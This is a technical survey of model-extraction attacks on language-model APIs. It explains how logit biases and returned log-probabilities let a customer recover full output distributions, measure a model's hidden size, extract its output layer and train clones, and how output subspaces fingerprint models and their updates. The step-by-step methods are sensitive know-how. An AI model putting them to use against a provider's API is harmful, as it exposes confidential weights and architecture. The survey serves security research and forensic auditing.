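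A low logit rank still allows some long-range behaviour. An ISAN with n + 1 numbers in its state can produce n random bits and then repeat them almost without error. A matrix of probabilities for the same task would need rank 2ⁿ, because each history allows a different continuation. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that the probability matrices of real models also have high rank. Different prompts lead to almost entirely different texts, so their rows of probabilities have almost no overlap and can't be combinations of one another.

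### Learning a model from its logits

A model with low logit rank may still be hard to copy from its text alone. One example is a "noisy parity" model, which outputs n random bits and then one more that indicates whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even. The last bit is wrong with some fixed probability below one half. This model has a logit rank of only 2, because a history affects later bits only through whether the number of ones so far in the secret positions is odd or even. Cryptographers generally assume that no efficient algorithm can find those positions from samples.

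Access to logits makes the problem easy. A learner can submit n bits with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. The logits for the last bit show whether that position is in the secret set, so n queries, one for each position, reveal the whole set.

The October paper proves a general result of this kind. The learner may submit any text and receives the exact logits of all V tokens. If the model has logit rank r and produces texts of length T, an algorithm can construct an ISAN whose distribution over texts is within ε of the model's in expected total variation distance. Its running time and number of queries are polynomial in r, V, T and 1/ε. The algorithm collects histories and futures, and adds a new pair whenever doing so raises the rank of the matrix. Since the rank can't exceed r at any position, it adds at most about rT pairs.

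The algorithm is polynomial but impractical as written. To check a single position, it may have to combine up to rV histories with rV futures. For r = 100 and V = 100,000, that is up to 100 trillion queries.

Real models have only approximately low rank, and the second paper, from December 2025, extends the theorem to them. The extended theorem requires that some matrix of rank r match the model's logits with a small average error, for histories and futures drawn separately from the model's own text. The new algorithm tests its predictions on fresh samples. When it finds a future on which they fail, it adds that future to its set and starts again. Each failure adds a new direction in an r-dimensional space, so this can happen only about r times per position, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm also solves for the weights at all positions together, because updating them one position at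 a time could make them grow exponentially.

This theorem requires the average error to fall as 1/r^C, where C is a large constant, but Golowich and colleagues measured a decline of about 1/r^0.1 in OLMo2-1b. At that rate, raising the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by only 37%. Mehrotra and colleagues also point out this gap and mention parallel work that relaxes the condition.

In a small practical demonstration, Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and obtained a copy of rank 4,000. Given "Once upon a time", the copy produced readable but clumsy text, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". Neither paper applies the method to a commercial model. To do that, a customer would first have to obtain all V logits from an API that returns only a few.

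## Recovering a full distribution from a restricted API

An API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens often leaves out a substantial share of the probability. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this on 3,200 predictions by a small model trained on mathematics problems. On average, 17.6% of the probability fell outside the top 20, and the API would not show how it was split among the other 151,916 tokens.

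A customer who can also set logit biases can use them to make the API return the hidden tokens, and so find the missing values. Researchers developed most of the methods in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI and Google still let customers combine biases with log-probabilities. Both companies have since changed their APIs, so the costs given here apply to the older interfaces. The methods also assume that the same request always gets the same answer, which is not true of every endpoint.

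### Comparing each token with a reference

The most reliable method compares every token with the most likely one, the reference token R. The customer first sends the prompt without a bias and notes log p_R. The customer then sends it again with a bias b on another token i, large enough to bring i into the visible top k. The new log-probabilities are

log p′ᵢ = zᵢ + b − log S′ and log p′_R = z_R − log S′

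where S′ is the new softmax denominator. The customer doesn't know S′, but it cancels when one line is subtracted from the other. Taking away b then leaves the gap between the two original logits, and adding log p_R turns this into a log-probability:

log pᵢ = log p_R + (log p′ᵢ − log p′_R) − b

With the hidden state (2, 1) and no bias, an API that shows the four-token model's top two tokens returns log-probabilities of −0.412 for C and −1.412 for A. With a bias of 10 on D, it returns −0.010 for D and −5.010 for C. D is now 5 ahead of C, and the bias added 10, so D's original logit is 5 below C's. Its original log-probability is therefore −0.412 − 5 = −5.412, as in the earlier table. A third call with a bias of 10 on B puts B ahead of C by 8, so B's original logit is 2 below C's and its original log-probability is −2.412.

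R always takes up one of the k visible places, so each call measures k − 1 other tokens, and recovering the full distribution takes about V/(k − 1) calls. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and k = 5, that is 25,000 calls, which would have cost about 12.5 cents at the prices Finlayson and colleagues assumed in 2024. With k = 20, recovery would take about 5,300 calls.

The bias must be large enough to raise a hidden token's logit to the level of the visible ones. OpenAI's limit of 100 was enough. Carlini and colleagues report that, for most models and the prompts they used, every token's logit was within 100 of the highest.

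They also found a way to get log-probabilities at several positions from each call. OpenAI had withdrawn an option that returned them for every position in the prompt, so they made the model generate the extra positions itself. They gave one token, x, a large bias and four others a slightly smaller one. The model then produced x repeatedly, while the other four stayed visible in the top five at every step. The customer uses x as the reference and corrects for the difference between the two biases.

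A reply of m tokens gives four logits for each of m prompts: the original, the original followed by x, the original followed by two x's, and so on. Each logit therefore takes only 1/(4m) calls. Longer replies also save money, because each call to gpt-3.5-turbo carried seven tokens of overhead. A one-token reply uses 2.25 tokens per logit, while a ten-token reply uses 0.45. Carlini and colleagues used this version on OpenAI's models.

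### Measuring k tokens per call

The reference token isn't strictly necessary. Suppose the customer adds a bias b to k tokens, and these fill the visible list with a total probability of S. All the other tokens together then have 1 − S. Removing the bias would multiply the weight of the visible tokens by e⁻ᵇ, so the total weight would fall from 1 to 1 − S + e⁻ᵇS. Dividing by this total gives the original probability:

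pᵢ = e⁻ᵇp′ᵢ / (1 − S + e⁻ᵇS)

The formula works even for k = 1, where a reference token would leave no room for any other token. With k = 5 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it reduces the number of calls from 25,000 to 20,000.

The formula can be inaccurate when the bias is large, because S is then so close to 1 that rounding errors can exceed 1 − S. For example, suppose the customer adds a bias of 10 to both B and D in one call. With exact log-probabilities, the formula gives the correct probability for D, 0.00446. If the API rounds them to three decimals, as −0.049 and −3.049, the result is 0.00470, which is 5% too high. With a bias of 20 and the same rounding, the result is nearly 19,000 times too small. The reference method only subtracts logarithms, so it still gives 0.00446 from log-probabilities rounded to three decimals.

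A smaller bias reduces the error but may not be enough to make the tokens appear in the API's output. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, this method needed 0.64 calls per logit instead of the theoretical 0.2, because they sometimes had to adjust the bias and query again. They mention openlogprobs, a program by Chiu that starts with a low bias for the whole vocabulary and raises it only for tokens that have not yet appeared.

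### When the bias can only be −1 or 0

A provider might respond by restricting the bias. Carlini and colleagues consider an API that shows only the most likely token's log-probability and accepts only biases of −1 and 0. The customer can no longer raise a hidden token to the top, but can still lower it, which increases the top token's probability. The size of this increase shows how likely the hidden token was.

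If the hidden token has probability p, a bias of −1 multiplies the softmax denominator by 1 + (1/e − 1)p. Let y be the top token's log-probability before the change and y′ its log-probability afterwards. Then

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

In the example, a bias of −1 on D raises C's log-probability from −0.412078 to −0.409254, and the formula gives D a probability of 0.00446. This method takes one call per token, plus one without a bias. But biasing an unlikely token barely changes C's log-probability. If D had a probability of one in ten million, the increase would be only about 0.00000006.

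### Recovering logits from the chosen token alone

The customer can recover the full distribution without any log-probabilities if the API accepts biases and always returns the most likely token. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) search for the smallest bias that makes the API return a given token. This bias equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit.

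In the example, the API returns C until the bias on D passes 5. A customer who starts with the range from 0 to 100 tries the midpoint, 50, and gets D, so the gap is below 50. Biases of 25, 12.5 and 6.25 also return D. Biases of 3.125 and 4.6875 return C, and 5.46875 returns D again. After seven calls, the gap lies between 4.69 and 5.47. This is called bisection, because each call halves the range. Once the customer has done this for every token, the softmax converts the gaps into the full distribution.

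Sometimes the API also shows the top token's original log-probability, unaffected by any bias. Nazir and colleagues point out that the customer can then find another token's log-probability without measuring the rest, by subtracting the smallest bias that makes that token rank first from the log-probability shown. For D, this is −0.412 − 5 = −5.412. OpenAI's API worked this way after the company stopped biases from changing the displayed log-probabilities.

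Morris and colleagues tested bisection on a simulated API built around Meta's Llama-2. Bisection recovered useful logits with fewer calls than estimating the probabilities from random samples. Very unlikely tokens almost never turn up in samples, but bisection needs only slightly more calls for them than for common ones.

Bisection takes log₂(B/ε) calls per token to narrow a range of width B to a width of ε. If B is 100 and ε is one millionth, that is 27 calls per token, or about 2.7 million for a vocabulary of 100,000. Finlayson and colleagues give 800,000, or eight calls per token. They appear to have used a base-10 logarithm, although each call only halves the range. An experiment in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) supports the higher figure. Bisection on a tiny model with a 512-token vocabulary needed about 14,020 answers per prompt, or roughly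 27 per token.

### Biasing many tokens at once

Bisection gives information about one token at a time, but a single response can constrain the logits of all of them. Suppose the customer adds 2 to A's logit, 1 to B's and 4 to D's. The logits become 4, 2, 3 and 2, so the API returns A. The customer now knows that A's original logit is at most 2 below C's, B's is at most 1 above A's, and D's is at least 2 below A's.

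Carlini and colleagues built an algorithm that uses such inequalities. It biases up to 300 tokens in each call and keeps a range of possible values for each token's gap to the top token. After each response, it narrows these ranges using all the inequalities collected so far.

The first version chooses the biases as if each token's logit were in the middle of its range. The top token then almost never wins, because it wins only if all 300 other logits fall below their midpoints. When another token wins, the answer sets a lower limit on that token's logit relative to the top token's. The answer directly sets upper limits on the other logits only when the top token wins. The second version chooses the biases as if each logit were about 98% of the way up its range. If the logits were spread evenly over their ranges, the top token would win once in 301 calls, so the possible answers are closer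 to equally likely and each one is more informative.

The table gives the precision and the number of queries per logit that Carlini and colleagues measured for each of their methods. Each extra bit of precision halves the error. The last column multiplies the queries per logit by 100,000 to give the total for a vocabulary of that size.

| Method | Log-probabilities shown | Bits of precision | Calls per logit | Calls for 100,000 tokens |
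|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Five tokens per call, no reference | Top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Bias of −1 or 0 | Top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Bisection | None | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Many tokens, midpoint biases | None | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Many tokens, balanced biases | None | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

The reference method needed the fewest calls per logit and was the most precise. Hiding the log-probabilities raised the number of calls per logit about fifteenfold, from 0.25 to 3.7, but still left 18 bits of precision. Bisection took fewer calls here than the estimated 2.7 million because it stopped at a much lower precision.

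Information theory limits how much further the number of calls per logit could fall. If the customer can bias 300 tokens, each answer has about 300 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 300, or 8.2, bits. Finding a logit to 18 binary places within a range of 100 takes log₂ 100 + 18, or 24.6, bits. Any method must therefore average at least about 3.0 calls per logit, and the best one in the table needs 3.7.

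This bound assumes that the logits are independent and spread evenly over the range. Carlini and colleagues expect that most real logits cluster together, which a better method could exploit. The logits are also far from independent, since a hidden state of d numbers determines all V of them.

### Rounding errors that reveal the missing constant

All these methods recover the logits only up to the shared constant that the softmax removes. This limit holds strictly only in exact arithmetic. Chen and Gong show that rounding on the server can reveal the constant, even if the API returns only the chosen token.

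Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the numbers grow. In the common 32-bit format, the gap is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and twice that just above it. Chen and Gong compare two models with two tokens each, one with logits of 30 and 28 and the other with 29.875 and 27.875. The logits differ by 2 in both models, so the probabilities are identical.

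The customer adds 2 to the first token's logit and about 4.0000014 to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token would win in both models. But in the first model, its total of 32.0000014 rounds down to 32, which ties with the first token. In the second model, its total of 31.8750014 rounds up, so it wins. If the server settles ties in favour of the first token, the two models give different answers.

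By repeating such tests with different biases, a customer can find the exact original value of one logit. The gaps between it and the other tokens' logits then give the rest. The search takes at most 52 calls if the customer already knows a suitable range for the logit, and otherwise has to cover several ranges. Chen and Gong did this with a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on three widely used serving programs. They recovered the exact value for all 128 prompts on each program, averaging about 119 calls.

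The constant therefore adds little to the roughly 14,000 answers per prompt that bisection had already taken for a vocabulary of only 512. However, Chen and Gong used only servers they ran themselves, and the method requires the logits to stay exactly the same from one call to the next. They have not shown that it works on a commercial API.

### Using the subspace to skip most of the vocabulary

The methods so far measure every token separately, although the logits lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues use this structure to recover later outputs with far fewer measurements. The customer first collects full outputs for d prompts, chosen so that no output is a linear combination of the others. These outputs form a basis of the subspace. For each new prompt, the customer measures only about d tokens and calculates the rest from the basis.

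The four-token model has a hidden size of 2, so two earlier outputs are enough. Suppose the customer has collected full outputs for two prompts whose hidden states are (1, 1) and (1, 2). The table lists the log-ratios to C for these outputs and for the new one.

| Token | First earlier output | Second earlier output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | Not measured |

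The value for A comes from the unbiased call, which showed both A and C. The value for D comes from the call with a bias of 10. The customer looks for weights x₁ and x₂ that reproduce both from the earlier outputs:

−x₁ − 2x₂ = −1

−3x₁ − 4x₂ = −5

The solution is x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1. Applying the same weights to B's row gives 3 × (−1) − 1 × (−1) = −2. B's log-probability is therefore −0.412 − 2 = −2.412, the same value the reference method gave with an extra call. The customer can do this calculation without knowing the hidden states or W.

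With d = 2, this saves one call out of three, but the saving is far greater in a large model. For V = 100,000, d = 4,096 and k = 5, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering a new output takes about 800 calls instead of 25,000. The figure of 800 assumes five tokens per call. The more stable reference method would take about 1,024 calls, which is still fewer by a factor of about 24, the ratio of V to d.

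The customer must first pay for the basis. At 25,000 calls for each of 4,096 outputs, finding it takes about 102 million calls, or $512 at 2024 prices. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the shortcut is worthwhile only for someone who needs more than d outputs. However, the basis can be reused as long as W stays the same, and one customer could publish it for everyone else.

The accuracy of the result also depends on which tokens the customer measures. In the example, B's log-ratio is half of D's minus half of A's, so an error of 0.01 in D's value causes an error of 0.005 in B's. If the measured tokens have nearly linearly dependent rows in W, small errors can grow. The customer can make this less likely by measuring somewhat more than d tokens and fitting the weights by least squares, which minimises the total squared error.

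The shortcut works with any method of measuring individual tokens, including those that need no log-probabilities. Bisection would take about 110,000 calls for 4,096 tokens, compared with 2.7 million for the whole vocabulary. If the best rate in Carlini and colleagues' tests, 3.7 calls per logit, held for those tokens, the total would fall to about 15,000 calls. The information-theoretic bound for 100,000 independent logits is far higher, at 300,000 calls. Finlayson and colleagues therefore argue that hiding log-probabilities does not protect a model for long if the API still accepts biases, because only the first d outputs require measuring the whole vocabulary.

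## Measuring hidden size and extracting the output layer

Once a customer has recovered the logits for enough prompts, the rank of the resulting matrix gives the hidden size, d. Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. both used this method to measure the hidden size of commercial models in 2024.

### Counting the dimensions

The customer sends more than d different prompts, recovers the logits for each, and stacks them in a matrix. The matrix's numerical rank is the estimate of d. To decide where the noise begins, the customer sorts the singular values from largest to smallest, divides each one by the next, and looks for the largest ratio.

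The three outputs of the four-token model in the previous section have log-ratios to C, for tokens A, D and B, of (−1, −3, −1), (−2, −4, −1) and (−1, −5, −2). If an error changes the last value to −1.99, the singular values are about 7.80, 1.04 and 0.0025. The first is 7.5 times the second, but the second is about 420 times the third, so the estimate is 2, which is correct. Using the largest difference instead of the largest ratio would have given 1.

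The customer doesn't know in advance how many prompts to send. With fewer than d, nearly every new output adds a dimension, so there is no drop in the singular values. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues saw the number of large singular values rise with the number of prompts up to 2,048 and then level off. Finlayson and colleagues keep collecting outputs until the number of outputs exceeds their rank by 100.

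The customer doesn't need to measure the whole vocabulary either. Measuring only m tokens keeps m rows of W, which almost always span all d dimensions if m is larger than d. If m were smaller than d, the rank would equal m, the number the customer chose, whatever the value of d. For V = 100,000, d = 4,096 and k = 5, measuring slightly more than 4,096 tokens on the same number of prompts takes about 4.2 million calls, compared with 102 million for full outputs. At the 2024 prices used earlier, the cost falls from $512 to about $21.

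The table gives Carlini and colleagues' results for six open models, using full logits. The last column is the error in the extracted output matrix, explained below.

| Model | True hidden size | Measured hidden size | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
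| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

Five of the six readings are within 1 of the true value. (GPT-2 Small reads low because its hidden states barely use 11 of their dimensions.)

The singular values can also show which final normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry from a vector before rescaling it, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed vector, which restores it. RMSNorm only rescales. Subtracting the average output over all prompts cancels the fixed vector, so the number of large singular values is d − 1 for LayerNorm and d for RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues found the LayerNorm pattern in two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but could not check GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted their data on it.

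### OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to test five of its production models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of measuring it | Cost of extracting W | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not extracted |
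| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not extracted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for the gpt-3.5-turbo models. According to one passage in the paper, extracting W also worked on all five models, but the results table marks the last three as not attempted, to keep their weights secure.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of 4,096 for the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from version 0125 and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They settled on 4,096 because hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the measured size. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would make a hidden size of 4,096 look like 4,600.

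This explanation is possible, but each corrupted output adds at most one dimension, so at least 8–9% of the outputs would have to be corrupted, nearly all in different directions. OpenAI's API returned several slightly different answers to the same request, and mixing values from two of them would produce a corrupted output. But Finlayson and colleagues designed their collection method to keep such answers apart. Collecting more data would test the explanation. If corruption continued at the same rate, every 1,000 additional prompts would raise the dimension count by 80 to 90, whereas the count would stay fixed if it reflected the true hidden size.

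The argument from powers of two is weak, since two of the original LLaMA models have hidden sizes of 5,120 and 6,656, and OpenAI's babbage-002 has 1,536. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rounds its estimates to multiples of 128 instead. The multiple 4,608 lies inside the measured range and would require almost no corruption. Even if OpenAI released the withheld figures, they might not settle the question, because they are for other versions of the model.

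Ellis and colleagues also measure hidden size without logit biases or top-k log-probabilities. Their method, NightVision, needs only the log-probability of each sampled token. They write prompts of unusual text, such as mixtures of scripts and emoji, so that the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They then sample each prompt up to a million times at a temperature of 2. Once they have sampled enough of the same tokens for enough of the prompts, they put those tokens' log-probabilities in a matrix and estimate the hidden size from its spectrum.

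On 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average, and four were exact. Getting within 30% of the true value took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' method with biases of −1 and 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden size is 4,096, even the largest budget did not produce enough common tokens to reveal all the dimensions.

### From hidden size to parameter count

Finlayson and colleagues then suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo uses about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known transformers with a hidden size of 4,096 have about that many. A model with far more or fewer would be unusually narrow or wide for its size, and such models often perform worse.

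A formula that Ellis and colleagues use shows what this guess depends on. For a model with L layers and the same proportions as Llama 3 8B, the parameter count is approximately

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

The first term covers the input and output matrices, and the second covers the layers. With V = 100,000, d = 4,096 and 32 layers, P is about 7.8 billion. With 64 layers, it is 14.8 billion. If the hidden size is actually 4,608, P is 9.8 billion with 32 layers. The guess therefore relies mostly on the usual practice of making wider models deeper, and less on the measured hidden size.

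The hidden size is even less informative about the parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In the formula, a single feed-forward network accounts for 10.5 of the 13 units per layer. Replacing it with eight experts of the same size raises the total from 7.8 billion parameters to about 47 billion, while the hidden size stays at 4,096. If each token passes through two experts, about 13 billion parameters are active. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that the total could be much higher for mixture-of-experts models, but the number of active parameters is uncertain too.

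Ellis and colleagues tried to narrow the range by timing the responses, since deeper models take longer to process a long prompt. Even with the true hidden size, their estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

### Extracting the output matrix

The calculation that gives the hidden size also gives most of the information in W. Let Q be the matrix with one column of logits per prompt, so that Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden states. The singular value decomposition splits Q into three matrices:

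Q = UΣRᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the columns of R. Σ has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Keeping only the d largest singular values and multiplying both sides by R gives

UΣ = QR = W(HR) = WG

where G = HR is a d-by-d matrix. The customer can compute UΣ from the outputs and so obtains W multiplied by G. G itself remains unknown because it depends on the hidden states. If the customer has only log-probabilities, the result is the same except that W has its average row subtracted.

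Any d independent outputs, placed side by side, also form such a matrix, but the decomposition is more precise because it combines more than d outputs. For the four-token model, the outputs for the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, 2) give the following.

| Token | Row of W | Row of the extracted matrix |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| C | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| D | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

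The extracted matrix preserves the linear relationships between tokens, but not lengths or angles. C's row is still the sum of A's and B's, and D's is still the negative of A's. The rows of A and B are perpendicular in W but only about 18 degrees apart in the extracted matrix, so a customer can't use these angles to judge which tokens the model treats as similar.

Checking the accuracy requires the true W. Carlini and colleagues multiplied the extracted matrix by the d-by-d matrix that brought it closest to W, then measured the root-mean-square difference between the entries. The errors ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0007 across the open models and OpenAI's ada and babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix. The fitting step does not account for this accuracy, because for LLaMA 7B it would reduce the error of a random matrix by only about 7%.

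### Why outputs cannot identify W exactly

More queries would not reveal G. For any invertible d-by-d matrix S, replacing W with WS⁻¹ and every hidden state h with Sh leaves the logits unchanged, because S⁻¹ and S cancel. Proving that W is unidentifiable also requires a real model that can produce the hidden states Sh, and Carlini and colleagues show how to build one.

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, which ends up as the final hidden state h. If we ignore normalisation, we can multiply the weights that write to this vector by an invertible matrix S, and the weights that read from it by S⁻¹. Each layer then receives the same input as before, but the final hidden state is Sh instead of h. The new model has different weights but gives the same outputs for every prompt.

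Normalisation restricts the choice of S. It rescales the vector according to its length, which most matrices would change. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so the construction still works for them, after an adjustment for the scaling factors that the model learns. With LayerNorm, S must also leave the direction of the all-ones vector unchanged, apart from a possible reversal. There are still infinitely many suitable matrices for any model of realistic size, and no outsider can tell from the outputs which one the provider uses. (In principle, an outsider could narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, but not further.)

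The unknown part, G, is fairly small compared with W. G contains d² numbers and W contains Vd, so the ratio is d/V. For LLaMA 7B, this is 16.8 million out of 131 million, or about one eighth.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a possible way around the proof. Companies often store the weights of large models in only 4 or 8 bits, so each weight can take only a small set of values. Almost any wrong choice of G would give weights outside this set. Finding the right G is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known for all cases, but particular cases might be easier.

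### What the extracted layer is good for

The extracted matrix contains a basis of the output subspace, which a customer can use to recover later outputs cheaply. Finlayson and colleagues point out that it can also be used to find tokens that can never rank first. The row of such a token lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, and multiplying W by G doesn't change which rows do.

Other uses need more than WG. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) studies how a model organises its vocabulary by computing the singular value decomposition of W itself. An unknown G would distort this decomposition, but knowing W up to a rotation would be enough, because a rotation changes neither the singular values nor the left singular vectors, which have one entry per token.

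The output layer is a small part of the model, with about 2% of the parameters in LLaMA 7B. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it, but they suggested that it could strengthen other attacks, or that changes in it could reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. They left open whether extraction threatens providers more than ordinary distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate an existing model's outputs.

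In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) extract the output layer, freeze it in a new model, and train the remaining layers to match the target's predictions. They don't need to know G, because the new layers can learn to produce G⁻¹h instead of h. The process took fewer than 10,000 queries and less than 24 hours on a GPU. A six-layer clone of the six-layer target had 7.3% higher perplexity than the original, and the two models' hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.977.

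The paper's target was distilGPT-2, a small open model with 81 million parameters, although its conclusion refers to a "production-grade" model. The method assumes that each query returns at least d + 1 unrounded logits, which is 769 for distilGPT-2. Commercial APIs have offered at most 20 log-probabilities.

The quality of the clone is also doubtful. The target's own perplexity in these tests was 1,826, which is about as uncertain as choosing among 1,826 equally likely tokens. The recurrent networks of 2017 scored below 60 on a different dataset, so something was probably wrong with the test or the model's setup. The clone's perplexity was within 7.3% of the target's, but matching such a poor score is weak evidence that the clone works. Clones with four to eight layers all had cosine similarities between 0.973 and 0.977, so this measure hardly distinguishes them. Gharami and colleagues did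 not train a clone without the extracted layer for comparison, so we cannot tell from their results whether extraction helped.

Extracting the inner layers directly would be far more damaging, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do it. Hasan and Vassilev (2026) have since made progress under much easier conditions in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*. They worked on small image classifiers and assumed that the attacker could send any vector straight into one feed-forward network and read its raw output. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the network's first-layer weights with an average cosine similarity above 0.91.

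In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete transformer block, including its attention and feed-forward parts, up to changes that don't affect its output. The largest block they recovered had about a million parameters. Their attacker knows the architecture, chooses arbitrary vectors as input, and sees the block's output directly. A customer of a text API, however, can send only tokens and sees a result only after dozens of blocks have processed them.

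## Identifying models and detecting updates from the output subspace

A model's output subspace can also serve as a signature that identifies the model. Someone with an output of unknown origin can check whether it lies in a candidate model's subspace. Lecture slides by Finlayson (2026), *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, describe a dispute over a model's identity. In September 2024, a developer announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. Three days later, an X user alleged that its API was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and deleting the word "claude" from the replies.

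### The residual test

The auditor needs a basis of the candidate's subspace and the log-probabilities from one output. For an open model, the columns of W provide the basis. For a closed one, the extracted matrix works just as well. The auditor converts both to log-ratios, then looks for the combination of basis vectors that comes closest to the output. If y is the output and the columns of B are the basis vectors, the remaining distance is

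residual = minimum over x of ‖y − Bx‖

This is a least-squares fit. If the output came from the candidate, the residual is zero apart from rounding errors.

In the four-token model, with C as the reference, D's log-ratio always equals A's plus twice B's. The output for the hidden state (2, 1) has log-ratios of −1 for A, −2 for B and −5 for D, which satisfies this relation. No hidden state of this model could produce an output with log-ratios of −1, −2 and −4, which has a residual of 0.41.

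Two log-ratios would not have been enough to test the candidate model. If the auditor had measured only the −1 for A and the −4 for D, the hidden state (1.5, 1) would have produced both exactly. In general, some hidden state of the candidate can match almost any d log-ratios, whichever model they came from. Only the log-ratios beyond the first d test the candidate, so the auditor needs at least d + 1 log-ratios, or d + 2 log-probabilities. Pythia-70m has a hidden size of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304, so a full output provides 49,791 log-ratios beyond the first 512.

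The auditor doesn't need to know the prompt, because the prompt affects the logits only through h, and the fit allows for every possible h. A provider therefore can't disguise a model by adding a hidden prompt that tells it to give a false name. Changing the temperature doesn't disguise it either, since this only rescales the logits.

Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints saved throughout training. They took an output from Pythia-70m at step 120,000 and fitted it to the subspaces of various checkpoints. It fitted its own checkpoint but not the one before or after, nor any checkpoint of the other Pythia models. The training between neighbouring checkpoints was therefore enough to change the subspace measurably. However, they plot the residuals for only one output and give no error rates.

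### What an update does to the subspace

Finlayson and colleagues also propose identifying what kind of update a provider has made by checking whether the logits for a fixed prompt have changed and whether the subspace has changed. Their Pythia experiment covers only the case in which training changed the whole model. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) tests several other cases on Gemma, an open Google model with a hidden size of 2,048.

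| Logits | Subspace | Suggested cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update | Proposed only |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or changes only to layers below W | Yang and Wu tested changes to lower layers; nobody tested a new prompt, but it can't affect W |
| Different | Changed in a few dimensions | LoRA update to W | Finlayson and colleagues proposed it; Yang and Wu tested it |
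| Different | Changed completely | Full fine-tune | Pythia copies; a later version of Gemma |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap method of fine-tuning. Instead of changing a weight matrix freely, it adds the product of two thin matrices. Applied to the output matrix, it replaces W with W + XY, where X has only r columns, often 16 to 64. The new logits are

(W + XY)h = Wh + X(Yh)

The new outputs are combinations of the d columns of W and the r columns of X, so they can add at most r dimensions to the old subspace. The auditor can start with the old subspace, add new outputs one at a time, and count how many increase its dimension.

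Yang and Wu did this with 300 outputs from each model. They used log-probabilities, so the unknown constant accounts for one dimension in every count.

| Model compared with Gemma | Average residual | Added dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.003 | 1 |
| Gemma with LoRA on attention layers | 0.0001–0.004 | 1 |
| Gemma with LoRA on W | 660,000–750,000 | 11–22 |
| Later version of Gemma | 550,000 | 300 |

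The residual alone would have been misleading, because it was larger for the lightly tuned copies than for the later version of Gemma. The number of added dimensions clearly separates the two. For the later version, 300 outputs added 300 dimensions, the most they could, and 3,000 outputs added 2,052, about the full hidden size. Yang and Wu could not tell from this whether Google had fine-tuned the old model extensively or trained a new one.

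The count doesn't reveal the rank of the LoRA update. Updates of rank 64 added only 11 or 22 dimensions, which Yang and Wu attribute to fine-tuning needing few directions. Some directions may also have been too weak to stand out from the noise. (The published pseudocode never adds a new direction to the subspace, so it would have counted all 300 outputs for LoRA on W. The reported figures make sense only if the actual program did add them.)

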